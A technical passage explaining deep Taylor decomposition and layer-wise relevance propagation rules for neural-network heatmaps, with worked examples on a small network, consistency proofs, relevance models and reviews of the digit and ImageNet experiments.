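*Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2016) describes the rule as sensitivity multiplied by saliency. The squared weight is the neuron's squared derivative, and the activation measures how strongly the pattern is present. The input affects the heatmap only through the activations, because the shares are the same for every image. Even an input of zero can therefore receive relevance. At (2, 0), the output is again 2.5 and the w²-rule gives (1.7, 0.8), so the zero input gets almost a third of the relevance. One of the roots behind this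 heatmap is (1.5, −0.5), whose negative coordinate would not be allowed if the inputs were brightness values.

**The z-rule.** A second option is to move straight towards the origin, with vᵢ = xᵢ. Since no bias is positive, every neuron is off at the origin, and the path must cross the boundary somewhere. Writing zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ for the contribution of input i to neuron j, we get

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ] · Rⱼ

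An input of zero now gets no relevance. But xᵢ and wᵢⱼ can have opposite signs, so some shares may be negative. At (2, 1), h₂ passes 0.67 to x₁ and −0.17 to x₂. The final heatmap, (2.0, 0.5), has no negative score only because h₁ passes a larger positive amount to x₂.

**The z⁺-rule.** This rule is for inputs that can't be negative, such as the activations of an earlier ReLU layer. It reduces only the inputs with positive weights and leaves the others alone, so vᵢ is xᵢ if wᵢⱼ is positive and zero otherwise. Once all those inputs have reached zero, only negative contributions remain and the neuron is certainly off. With w⁺ᵢⱼ = max(0, wᵢⱼ), the rule is

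Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖw⁺ₖⱼ] · Rⱼ

In the small network, h₂ now passes its whole 0.5 to x₁, and the heatmap is (1.83, 0.67).

**The zᴮ-rule.** Pixels usually have a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value hᵢ, with zero somewhere in between or at one end. This rule moves towards the least favourable image for the neuron, in which every pixel with a positive weight is at its lowest value and every pixel with a negative weight is at its highest. With w⁻ᵢⱼ = min(0, wᵢⱼ), the rule is

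Rᵢ = Σⱼ [qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ] · Rⱼ, where qᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ − hᵢw⁻ᵢⱼ

If both inputs of the small network range from 0 to 2, the least favourable image for h₂ is (0, 2). The numerators are 4 for x₁ and −1 + 2 = 1 for x₂, so h₂ passes relevance of 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂. The heatmap is (1.73, 0.77).

The following table shows all the roots and shares at (2, 1):

| Rule | Root for h₁ | Root for h₂ | Passed on by h₁ | Passed on by h₂ | Heatmap |
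|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (1, 0) | (1.8, 1.1) | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.1) | (1.4, 1.1) |
| z | (0.67, 0.33) | (1.67, 0.83) | (1.33, 0.67) | (0.67, −0.17) | (2.0, 0.5) |
| z⁺ | (0.67, 0.33) | (1.75, 1) | (1.33, 0.67) | (0.5, 0) | (1.83, 0.67) |
| zᴮ, bounds 0 and 2 | (0.67, 0.33) | (1.8, 1.1) | (1.33, 0.67) | (0.4, 0.1) | (1.73, 0.77) |

All four heatmaps add up to 2.5, but the second input's share ranges from 20% under the z-rule to 44% under the w²-rule. The rules differ on h₂ mostly because its weight for x₂ is negative. For this connection, the z-rule gives x₂ a negative score, the z⁺-rule gives it zero, and the w²- and zᴮ-rules give it a positive score. The positive score makes sense under the zᴮ-rule because x₂ was only 1, and h₂ would have been lower if x₂ had been 2.

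The credit depends on how high x₂ could have gone. If the upper bound were 10 instead of 2, the zᴮ-rule would give (1.49, 1.01) for the same network and input. With very wide bounds on both sides of zero, the shares approach |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|. Montavon and colleagues mention that older methods for ranking input variables also used absolute weights, but without the activations that tie the result to a particular input.

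Only the w²-rule always uses the nearest root. The other three rules move in a direction that can miss the nearest allowed root. For h₁, the z⁺-rule's root is 1.49 away from (2, 1), while the root (1, 0) is also non-negative and only 1.41 away. According to the 2016 paper, the z⁺ direction is not necessarily optimal, but it always reaches an allowed root without a search.

### Why three of the rules are consistent

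Montavon and colleagues prove that the w²-, z⁺- and zᴮ-rules are consistent for every detection-pooling network with biases at or below zero, provided the inputs lie in the domain that the rule is meant for. All three have the form

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ] · Rⱼ

with qᵢⱼ equal to wᵢⱼ², xᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ or the zᴮ numerator. If no qᵢⱼ is negative and the denominators are above zero, the rest is short. Every Rᵢ is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so the heatmap is positive. Summing over the inputs makes each neuron's shares add up to 1, so

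Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ hⱼ = f(x)

and the heatmap is conservative.

The numerators of the w²- and z⁺-rules are clearly never negative. For the zᴮ-rule, we split each weight into its positive and negative parts and regroup:

qᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − lᵢ) · w⁺ᵢⱼ + (xᵢ − hᵢ) · w⁻ᵢⱼ

Both factors in the first product are zero or more, and both factors in the second are zero or less, so neither product can be negative.

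This leaves the case in which a denominator is zero. The rule then can't pass anything on, so the proof has to show that the neuron had no relevance to begin with:

- Under the w²-rule, a zero denominator means that all the neuron's weights are zero. Its output is max(0, bⱼ), which is zero because the bias isn't positive.
- Under the z⁺-rule, it means that no input makes a positive contribution. The weighted sum plus the bias is at most zero, so the neuron is off.
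- Under the zᴮ-rule, it means that the image is already the least favourable one for this neuron, apart from pixels that have no weight. Each contribution is then zero or negative, and the neuron is off again.

All three cases rely on the condition on the biases. Without it, a neuron with a bias of +1 and an input of zero would output 1, but the z⁺-rule could not assign that output to any input.

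The conservation half of this proof holds for the z-rule because an active neuron's contributions add up to hⱼ − bⱼ, which is at least hⱼ, so the denominator is positive. The positivity half does not hold, since zᵢⱼ can be negative.

None of the rules needs a search, so once we choose one, the solution is unique and takes only a few matrix operations to compute. For the z⁺-rule at (2, 1), we divide the relevances by the two denominators, 3 and 4, to get 2/3 and 1/8. We multiply these by the positive weights and sum, which gives 2/3 + 2/8 = 0.917 for x₁ and 0.667 for x₂, then multiply by the inputs to get (1.83, 0.67). The w²-rule needs even less computation, because its shares don't depend on the image and can be stored.

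### How the rules relate to LRP

Bach and colleagues had published similar rules five months earlier, without deriving them from root points. They regard LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and they propose several. The simplest, which later papers call LRP-0, divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / zⱼ] · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ

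This looks like the z-rule, but the denominator includes the bias, so the inputs of neuron j together receive Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) instead of Rⱼ. In the small network, this factor is 1.5 for h₁ and 6 for h₂, so both neurons pass on 3 and the heatmap is (6, 0). Bach and colleagues describe the difference as relevance that the bias absorbs or injects, and suggest distributing it among the inputs if necessary, a correction the z-rule does not need.

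When zⱼ is close to zero, the fraction in LRP-0 can become very large. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the denominator if zⱼ is positive or zero, and subtracting it if zⱼ is negative. This also removes some relevance, and weakly active neurons lose the largest share. With ε = 0.5, a value chosen to be large for illustration, h₁ passes on a fifth less than under LRP-0 and h₂ passes on half as much. The heatmap becomes (3.6, 0.3). Montavon and colleagues point out that the zᴮ-rule also has extra terms in its denominator, but those terms are meant to keep the scores positive.

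The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of the 2015 supplement by Montavon and colleagues, it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [α · z⁺ᵢⱼ / (Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ + b⁺ⱼ) − β · z⁻ᵢⱼ / (Σₖ z⁻ₖⱼ + b⁻ⱼ)] · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The superscripts again mark positive and negative parts. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign between the two terms and required α + β = 1, which is the same rule with the sign of β reversed. A larger β makes evidence against the prediction more visible, and α must grow with it to keep the total unchanged.

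With α = 1 and β = 0, the second term vanishes. If the inputs are non-negative and the biases are not positive, the remaining term is the z⁺-rule. Deep Taylor decomposition thus gives a reason for one setting of the parameters that Bach and colleagues had left open. It doesn't support other popular settings, such as α = 2 and β = 1. At the input (2, 1), that setting gives relevances of (3.67, 1.19), which total 4.86 because the negative biases receive −2.36 between them.

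### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

Applying LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network gives the same result as gradient × input but takes more steps. Sixt and Landgraf trace this equivalence to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues.

The proof works backwards from the output. Suppose that in some layer, every neuron's relevance is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

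Rⱼ = hⱼ · ∂f/∂hⱼ

This is true at the output itself, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to f is 1. Inserting it into LRP-0 gives the relevance one layer further down:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (hⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂f/∂hⱼ

The ratio hⱼ/zⱼ is 1 for an active ReLU neuron, because hⱼ and zⱼ are equal, and 0 for an inactive one. These are also the values of the ReLU's derivative, so by the chain rule the sum equals ∂f/∂xᵢ. The relevance is therefore xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and the same step works for the next layer down.

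The argument holds with biases as long as zⱼ includes them, so LRP-0 and gradient × input both give (6, 0) in the small network. Without biases, the z-rule and LRP-0 are the same, so all three methods agree and are conservative.

The equality between LRP and gradient × input depends on the ReLU. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) contains a version of the proof for other activation functions. For these, LRP is the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a neuron's output to its input replaces the derivative of its activation function. For tanh at an input of 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is 0.07, so LRP would pass far more relevance through such a neuron than gradient × input would.

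Gradient × input also has a practical benefit. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that it involves no fractions, so it doesn't need the ε, with its somewhat arbitrary value, that an explicit implementation requires.

They also show how to get the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 from ordinary gradient software. They rewrite each neuron as its positive contributions times a correction factor, and have the software treat the factor as a constant. This changes the network's gradient but not its prediction. In the small network, the positive part of h₂ is 2x₁, which equals 4 at (2, 1). The neuron's output is 0.5, so the factor is 0.125 and the rewritten neuron is 0.25x₁. Its gradient times the input is 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as under the z⁺-rule.

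Researchers still use different LRP rules for different kinds of network. According to Arras and colleagues, the ε-rule works well for language models. For the convolutional layers of image models, researchers have had better results with the αβ-rule or with the γ-rule, which is a compromise between the z- and z⁺-rules.

### The experiment with pairs of digits

Montavon and colleagues tested the one-layer case on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image was 28 × 56 pixels and showed two digits side by side. The network had to detect whether either digit was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. The other digit, between 4 and 9, was a distractor.

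The network summed the outputs of 400 hidden neurons into a single score. The target score was 100 if there was a digit to detect and 0 if there wasn't. Training on these numbers instead of a yes-or-no decision pushed the network to give all positive images about the same amount of relevance to distribute. The biases started at zero and could only become negative, as the theory requires.

Black pixels had the value −0.5 and white pixels 1.5. This ruled out the z⁺-rule, which requires non-negative inputs, so the comparison covered sensitivity analysis, Taylor decomposition at the nearest root, and deep Taylor decomposition with the w²- and zᴮ-rules.

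All four methods placed most of the relevance on the digit to be detected, but the heatmaps looked different:

- Sensitivity analysis gave patchy heatmaps, strong for some images and weak for others. A considerable amount of relevance lay along the border of the image, where there is nothing to see.
- Taylor decomposition picked out the digit more selectively but left parts of it uncovered.
- The w²-rule gave similar heatmaps to Taylor decomposition, but they were blurred and didn't quite line up with the strokes.
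- The zᴮ-rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the whole digit and lined up well with it.

The formulas partly explain this. The w²-rule's shares don't depend on the pixel values, so it can't follow the exact strokes of a particular digit. Under the zᴮ-rule, which does use the pixel values, a black pixel gets no relevance from neurons that have a positive weight for it, but it does get some from neurons with a negative weight. This is probably one reason why relevance spreads beyond the white strokes.

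To check conservation, Montavon and colleagues plotted the sum of each heatmap's scores against the network's output. For a conservative method, all the points lie on the diagonal. Both deep Taylor rules were conservative, but Taylor decomposition lost a large fraction of the relevance. Sensitivity analysis doesn't redistribute the output, so its plot only allows comparisons of strength between images.

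Histograms of the individual pixel scores showed no negative scores for either deep Taylor rule and mostly positive scores for Taylor decomposition. The theory guarantees positive scores only at an exact nearest root, and the search stopped before reaching one. The zᴮ-rule's histogram had a shorter tail than those of the methods based on the nearest root, so the rule gave fewer pixels very high scores and spread the relevance more widely.

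For deep Taylor decomposition, these plots mainly test the code, since the proofs guarantee the result. They are more informative about Taylor decomposition, because no theorem establishes how much relevance it will lose. The claim that the zᴮ-rule's heatmaps are better is based on looking at examples. Montavon and colleagues didn't measure how much relevance fell on the right digit.

The supplement compares the same heatmaps with those from LRP's own rules, and deep Taylor decomposition is not better in every respect. Its heatmaps looked similar across all the networks tested, while LRP needed different parameters for each. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, LRP worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet but produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. Some LRP settings left relevance on the distractor or put negative relevance in the black areas. The negative relevance in black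 areas may come from the pixel coding, since a black pixel has the value −0.5 and contributes negatively wherever its weight is positive.

LRP's heatmaps, however, were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that LRP was better in these respects and leave explaining why to future work.

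## Min-max and training-free relevance models for deep networks

In a one-layer network, the relevance of a hidden neuron equals its activation, so it has a short formula that can be expanded. With more layers, a hidden neuron's relevance also depends on how the layers above process its activation, so that formula no longer describes it.

Adding a second layer to the small network shows the difference. We keep h₁ and h₂ but replace their sum with another ReLU neuron:

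f = max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.5)

At (2, 1), h₁ is still 2, h₂ is still 0.5, and the output is still 2.5. The two neurons contribute 2 and 1 to the output neuron, so the z⁺-rule gives h₁ two thirds of the relevance, 1.67, and h₂ the other 0.83. While the output neuron is active, the relevance of h₁ is

h₁ · (h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.5) / (h₁ + 2h₂)

This expression involves both hidden neurons and a division, and every further layer would make it longer. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the activations in one layer determine everything above it, so a neuron's relevance is always a function of the activations in the layer below. But this function contains the rest of the forward pass and all of the redistribution back down.

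A relevance model is a function that predicts a neuron's relevance from the activations below. We expand this function instead of the true relevance function, which is more complex. The two models that Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2015 both have the structure of the one-layer network, so the w²-, z⁺- and zᴮ-rules still apply. In their 2016 workshop paper, they describe this as a general strategy of starting from a decomposition that is correct for a single neuron, then adding layers while departing from it as little as possible.

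Both models assume that the network alternates between layers of detection neurons and layers of pooling neurons. Detection neurons, with activations hⱼ, apply weights and a ReLU to their inputs xᵢ, which are pixels or activations from a lower layer. Each pooling neuron, with activation pₖ, combines the activations of a group of detection neurons, for example by taking their sum or maximum. The index l refers to detection neurons in the next layer up.

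### The min-max relevance model

The min-max model is a small one-layer network that learns to predict the relevance Rₖ of a pooling neuron:

yⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢvᵢⱼ + aⱼ)

R̂ₖ = Σⱼ yⱼ

The hat marks a prediction. The weights vᵢⱼ belong to the relevance model and can differ from the network's own weights. The bias aⱼ changes from image to image, because it depends on the relevances in the layer above:

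aⱼ = min(0, Σₗ Rₗvₗⱼ + dⱼ)

The name "min-max" refers to the functions min(0, ·) and max(0, ·) in these formulas, not to minimax games.

The bias lets the upper layers switch off parts of the model. In the task with pairs of digits, for example, the distractor activates neurons in the first layer but shouldn't count towards the output. If none of the relevance in the layer above matches the pattern that unit j detects, aⱼ can become so negative that the unit stays off. The min(0, ·) keeps the bias from being positive, as the one-layer theory requires.

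The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train vᵢⱼ, vₗⱼ and dⱼ to minimise the average of (R̂ₖ − Rₖ)² over the training data.
2. For the image in question, calculate the relevances Rₗ in the layer above, and from them the biases aⱼ.
3. Give each unit of the relevance model its own output as relevance, Rⱼ = yⱼ.
4. Pass this relevance on to the inputs with one of the one-layer rules, using vᵢⱼ in place of wᵢⱼ.

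The min-max relevance model is trained to predict Rₖ, the score that the z⁺-rule assigns in the layer above. Montavon and colleagues call this target the "true relevance", but it is only the output of another heatmapping step.

Suppose training has produced a model for h₁ with a single unit, input weights of 1 and 1, a weight of 0.7 for the output's relevance, and d = −3 (these numbers are invented). At (2, 1), the output's relevance is 2.5, so the bias is min(0, 0.7 · 2.5 − 3) = −1.25 and the unit's output is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75. If the output's relevance were zero, the bias would be −3 and the unit's output would be zero for the same input.

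The relevance of h₁ should have been 1.67, so this model distributes 0.08 too much. Even with a perfect model for h₂, the heatmap would add up to 2.58 instead of 2.5. This is the fitting error in the footnote to the 2015 table. Rescaling the yⱼ to add up to Rₖ would correct the total but wouldn't make the model more accurate.

The heatmap is not unique either, because it depends on the weights vᵢⱼ. The squared error is a non-convex function of the parameters, so training from a different random start may produce different weights and a different heatmap. Even a perfect fit may leave the weights undetermined. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in the data, the input weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) give identical predictions, but the z⁺-rule splits the relevance evenly between the pixels with the first pair and gives it all to one pixel with the second.

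Training also doesn't remove every approximation. The bias aⱼ depends on the relevances in the layer above, which depend on the inputs. Montavon and colleagues consider this dependence weak and hold aⱼ fixed while they expand yⱼ.

### The training-free relevance model

The second model needs no training because it takes its weights from the network itself. Its derivation assumes that we have already explained the layer above with the z⁺-rule, so that pooling neuron k has received

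Rₖ = Σₗ [pₖw⁺ₖₗ / Σₘ pₘw⁺ₘₗ] · Rₗ

where m runs over all the pooling neurons below neuron l. The activation pₖ appears in every term, so we can take it out of the sum:

Rₖ = pₖ · dₖ, with dₖ = Σₗ [w⁺ₖₗ / Σₘ pₘw⁺ₘₗ] · Rₗ

The output of the one-layer network was a plain sum of detection neurons. To get such a sum here, we multiply and divide by it:

Rₖ = (Σⱼ hⱼ) · cₖ · dₖ, with cₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ hⱼ

The derivation is exact up to this point. The pooling ratio cₖ is the network's actual pooling output divided by the sum of the pooled activations. It is 1 for sum-pooling and 3/4 for max-pooling over two neurons with activations 3 and 1. The top-down term dₖ is the relevance that neuron k receives per unit of activation. In the small network, cₖ is 1 because each hidden neuron forms its own pool, and dₖ is 0.83 for h₁ and 1.67 for h₂.

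The approximation comes in the next step. Both cₖ and dₖ depend on the activations hⱼ, but Montavon and colleagues treat them as constants when they expand Rₖ. What remains is a sum of ReLU neurons times a fixed positive number, which is the one-layer network on a different scale. Expanding it at zero divides the relevance within a pool in proportion to the activations:

Rⱼ = [hⱼ / (sum of the activations in the pool)] · Rₖ

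The one-layer rules then take Rⱼ down to the inputs, using the network's own weights wᵢⱼ.

We never need to calculate the constants cₖ and dₖ, which drop out of both rules because multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive factor changes neither its root points nor the shares of its inputs. For the same reason, the shares add up to 1 however bad the approximation is. Unlike an error in the min-max model, an error in the training-free model leaves the heatmap's total exactly right, so checking conservation cannot detect it.

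### How constant the constant terms are

In the journal version, Montavon and colleagues defend the approximation with an argument for each term. The pooling ratio stays the same if all the activations in a pool grow by the same factor, or if neurons swap activations. They argue that in a large pool, independent changes to single neurons amount to many such swaps. This argument is less convincing for small pools. In the example with activations 3 and 1, switching off the weaker neuron raises the ratio from 0.75 to 1.

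The argument for the top-down term is that a pool affects this term most directly through a single term in the denominator, to which many other neurons also contribute. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues describes the dependence as "diluted by two nested sums".

The small network is a hard test of this, since its denominator has only two terms. The top-down term for h₁ is

1 − 0.5 / (h₁ + 2h₂)

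Raising h₁ from 2 to 2.1 changes the term from 0.833 to 0.839, so it is almost constant near the input. But the expansion has to hold all the way to the root, which is at (0.67, 0.33) under the z⁺-rule. The term falls to 0.5 halfway to the root and reaches zero three quarters of the way, at (1, 0.5), because the output neuron switches off there. From there to the root, the actual relevance of h₁ is zero, although h₁ is still active and the relevance model still predicts a positive value.

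The output neuron's bias of −0.5 causes all of this variation. Without the bias, the term would be 1 wherever the output neuron is active. Negative weights in the upper layer can have a similar effect, because they lower the upper neuron's activation but don't appear in the denominator of the z⁺-rule.

Sixt and Landgraf object that no such constant can hold for all inputs, since a different input can produce a completely different output and therefore different relevances. They accept that the approximation could be correct locally if the root is in the same linear region as the input, but many roots in their experiments were outside that region. For the z⁺-rule, I think they still concede slightly too much, because the change from 0.833 to 0.839 above occurs within a single linear region.

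Later accounts leave out the pooling ratio and write a neuron's relevance as its activation times a positive constant. Samek and colleagues used this form in 2016, and it also appears in the 2017 tutorial. The justification starts at the output, where the relevance equals the activation and the constant is exactly 1. If the form holds in one layer, the propagation rule gives each neuron in the layer below its activation times a nearly constant factor, so the same argument applies to the next layer down. This argument doesn't bound the error, which could grow with every layer.

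### The complete algorithm

With the training-free model, computing a heatmap takes one pass in each direction:

1. Run the network forwards and store all the activations.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its score.
3. Move down through the network, using the z⁺-rule in every detection layer except the first and dividing relevance in proportion to activation in every pooling layer.
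4. In the first layer, use the zᴮ-rule for pixels or the w²-rule for inputs without bounds.
5. For colour images, add up the relevance of each pixel's three colour channels.

The upper layers must use the z⁺-rule because the derivation of dₖ relies on it. Under the w²-rule, a neuron with zero activation could still receive relevance, which is impossible if relevance is activation times a constant. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues note more generally that the choice of relevance model depends on how we calculated the relevance.

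In the small two-layer network, h₁ and h₂ have relevances of 1.67 and 0.83. If we use the zᴮ-rule with bounds of 0 and 2 in the first layer, the heatmap is (1.78, 0.72). The w²-rule gives (1.5, 1) and the z⁺-rule gives (1.94, 0.56). Each heatmap adds up to 2.5.

### Layers and biases that the theory leaves out

The networks that people want to explain often have positive biases, which the theory doesn't allow. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance, so they add max(0, bⱼ) to the denominators of the z⁺- and zᴮ-rules. If a neuron's inputs make positive contributions of 3 and its bias is 1, a quarter of the relevance goes to the bias. The pixel scores then add up to less than the output, so the "yes" for the training-free method's consistency in the 2015 table doesn't apply to such networks.

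Normalization layers, which rescale activations, don't fit the theory either. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues passed the relevance back through them unchanged. In their tutorial, they also mention a rule by Binder and colleagues that applies a Taylor expansion to the normalization itself. Batch normalization is easier to handle, because after training it only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds another. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues recommend merging these numbers into the neighbouring layer's weights and biases before computing any heatmaps. This can make a negative bias positive.

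For max-pooling, Bach and colleagues had used a different rule, which gives all the relevance to the most active neuron in the pool. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 2.9, that rule gives the second neuron nothing, while the training-free model gives it 49%. The training-free model thus avoids a sudden jump in the heatmap when a different neuron becomes the most active.

The tutorial advises people who train their own networks to prefer sum- or average-pooling, keep all biases at or below zero, and use few fully connected layers, because relevance tends to spread over too many neurons in those layers. So although the method has no parameters of its own to train, it matches its theory best on networks built and trained this way.

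The constant-term idea also works for some neurons that aren't ReLUs. LSTM networks, which process sequences such as sentences, multiply a "signal" by a "gate" between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through:

sigmoid(z_g) · tanh(z_s)

Here z_g and z_s are the weighted sums inside the gate and the signal neuron. Samek and colleagues show in their chapter that we can again multiply this product by a constant and use the result as a relevance model. The gate is never zero, so the product is zero only when z_s is zero. Reaching the nearest root therefore changes only the signal, and the signal gets all the relevance.

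The first-order term is accurate only for weak signals, because it replaces tanh(z_s) with z_s. This overstates the signal by 8% at z_s = 0.5 and more than doubles it at z_s = 2. The rule does not account for this error and passes on exactly the relevance it receives. In experiments by Arras and colleagues on standard LSTMs, the rule clearly outperformed two alternatives that split the relevance between signal and gate, one equally and the other in proportion to their activations.

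### The two-layer experiment with digits

Montavon and colleagues compared sensitivity analysis, Taylor decomposition and both versions of deep Taylor decomposition on a deeper network for the task with pairs of digits. Its first layer had 400 detection neurons, which the network summed in groups of four into 100 pooling neurons. The second layer had another 400 detection neurons, and their sum was the output. The biases again had to be zero or negative.

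Both deep Taylor versions used the z⁺-rule in the top layer and the zᴮ-rule in the first. They differed only in the relevance model used to propagate relevance from the 100 pooling neurons to the pixels. According to the journal version, the min-max model was trained in parallel with the network, with similar settings.

With the extra layer, sensitivity analysis and Taylor decomposition produced noisy, incomplete heatmaps and placed some relevance on the distractor. Sensitivity analysis also placed some along the empty border of the image. The two deep Taylor versions covered the whole digit and were less affected by the distractor, and their heatmaps looked much like those for the one-layer network.

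As the theory predicts, the training-free heatmaps were exactly conservative and the min-max heatmaps nearly so, while Taylor decomposition again lost relevance. Neither deep Taylor version gave any negative scores.

The min-max and training-free heatmaps were of similar quality. In the journal version, Montavon and colleagues take this as a sign that treating cₖ and dₖ as constants also works in practice. I think the evidence is fairly weak. Sum-pooling makes cₖ exactly 1, so the experiment tested only dₖ, and only over a single step. Both methods also started from the same relevances in the pooling layer and used the same rule at the bottom, so similar heatmaps are not very surprising. The comparison was by eye, and the min-max model is not an exact standard because it holds its top-down bias fixed.

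### CaffeNet and GoogleNet

Montavon and colleagues then applied the training-free method to CaffeNet and GoogleNet without changing either network. Both were trained to classify images from the ImageNet competitions, and the test images came from the free collections Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons.

The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matchsticks and the wheels of a motorcycle. In pictures with two frogs or two stupas, they marked both. They mostly ignored distracting patterns, such as horizontal lines above the cat and the grass behind the motorcycle. Sensitivity analysis gave one frog more importance than the other and missed part of the shark's outline.

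The method did less well on two of the pictures, one of overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and the other of a scooter in a busy street. In both, it assigned a significant amount of relevance to the background. Montavon and colleagues suggest that both the network and the heatmapping method had trouble with these scenes, but the heatmaps alone can't show how much each contributed.

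The two networks gave similar heatmaps, though GoogleNet's were sharper and put more relevance on the objects. The journal version attributes this to GoogleNet's higher accuracy and CaffeNet's greater reliance on context. But some of the difference comes from the first layer, which moves its filters across the image four pixels at a time in CaffeNet and two in GoogleNet. These step sizes are visible as a pattern in an enlarged heatmap of a volcano.

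These examples show that the method runs on large networks and produces plausible pictures. They are weaker evidence that the pictures are correct, since a simple edge detector would also have traced the fin and the outline of the volcano. Montavon and colleagues report no accuracy measurements for these photographs and refer readers to a separate study of similar methods.

### Comparison with LRP on deep networks

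The supplement to the 2015 paper compares deep Taylor decomposition with LRP's αβ- and ε-rules on both digit networks and on two image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet. It applies deep Taylor decomposition with the min-max model to the two-layer digit network and with the training-free model to the image classifiers.

As on the one-layer network, deep Taylor decomposition needed no tuning, while LRP gave sharper heatmaps. LRP's heatmaps also showed less of the pattern caused by the filters' step size. But the LRP setting that suited CaffeNet, α = 2 and β = 1, made the heatmaps for GoogleNet too sparse.

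This comparison is partly between different settings of the same method. With α = 1 and β = 0, the αβ-rule is the z⁺-rule and treats positive biases the same way. LRP with this setting therefore differs from the training-free method only in the first layer and in how it handles some pooling layers. According to the 2017 tutorial, this was also the more stable setting on GoogleNet.

The tutorial reports that a β above zero makes heatmaps of images sparser, which probably explains part of LRP's sharpness. Such a β subtracts relevance from inputs that reduce a neuron's activation. The training-free method can't do this without producing negative scores, so keeping its heatmaps positive may cause some of the blurring.

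The same research group later moved away from using one rule throughout the hidden layers. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues recommend the ε-rule for the upper, fully connected layers of an image classifier, and the γ-rule or the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers below. They find that setting α = 1 and β = 0 tends to highlight too much in image classifiers, but still suggest trying it first in the hidden layers of an unfamiliar ReLU network because it leaves no parameters to choose.

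### Whether the min-max model is worth training

The min-max model has two advantages. It can learn how relevance depends on the layer below, including cases like the small network, where the top-down term falls to zero before the hidden neuron switches off. We can also measure its error by comparing its predictions with the relevances on new images.

A relevance model can be large even for the digit network, which has 668,000 weights and biases. If the model had as many detection units as the layer it explains, it would need about 788,000 parameters, more than the network itself. A deeper network would need more relevance models for its other hidden layers, and any change to the network would mean training them all again.

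A more serious problem is that the heatmap depends on the relevance model's weights rather than the network's. The relevance model may predict relevance accurately from pixels that the network ignores, if those pixels are correlated with the ones the network uses. The heatmap would then highlight the wrong pixels even though the fitting error is small. The training-free model avoids this problem because it uses the network's own weights.

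In the only published comparison, the extra training brought no visible improvement. Nobody appears to have trained a min-max relevance model since, although an obscure example may exist. The 2017 tutorial and the chapter by Samek and colleagues both derive deep Taylor decomposition without mentioning the min-max model. Researchers outside the group have also used simpler assumptions. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) presents the relevance model as a ReLU activation times a constant. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) assumes that a neuron's relevance depends only on the layer below and combines several existing rules.

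The most similar later method is probably PatternAttribution (Kindermans et al., 2018). Sixt and Landgraf describe it as a way to learn root points from data, so it trains a different part of the decomposition. Most later work on LRP has used fixed rules. *A Model-Agnostic Solution To Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Lee et al., 2025) defines such rules for 47 basic operations, including addition and matrix multiplication, so that relevance can pass through a network without architecture-specific settings.

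## What makes a heatmap unique

Calling a heatmap unique can mean two things. Usually it means that an algorithm returns only one heatmap for a given network and input, once someone has chosen the algorithm's rule. It can also mean that only that rule satisfies some principle, which is much harder to establish.

In the 2015 table by Montavon and colleagues, a method has a unique solution if it always gives the same heatmap for the same network and input. Two methods can both meet this condition and still give different heatmaps. For example, at (2, 1) in the small network with f = h₁ + h₂, the w²-rule always gives (1.4, 1.1) and the z⁺-rule always gives (1.83, 0.67), so x₂ gets 44% of the relevance under the w²-rule and 27% under the z⁺-rule.

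For deep Taylor decomposition, the stronger claim depends on the root points, because each propagation rule is a way of choosing them. In their 2016 workshop paper, Montavon and colleagues drew several possible roots for a single ReLU neuron. Sixt and Landgraf examined how far the theory narrows this choice. They analysed the repeated use of Taylor's theorem rather than any particular rule, so their results apply to the whole family of rules.

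### Where the root points may lie

A valid root must lie in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working neuron by neuron does not avoid this limit, because the roots that are valid for a layer's relevances all lie within one linear region of the network from that layer upwards.

The proof starts at the output, where the relevance is the output itself, and works downwards. We compute each layer's relevance from the slopes of the relevance above it, so every kink in the upper layers carries over to the lower ones. In the two-layer version of the small network, for example, the output neuron switches off on the way to the z⁺-rule's root for h₁, so the root is in a different region even though h₁ itself is linear all the way there.

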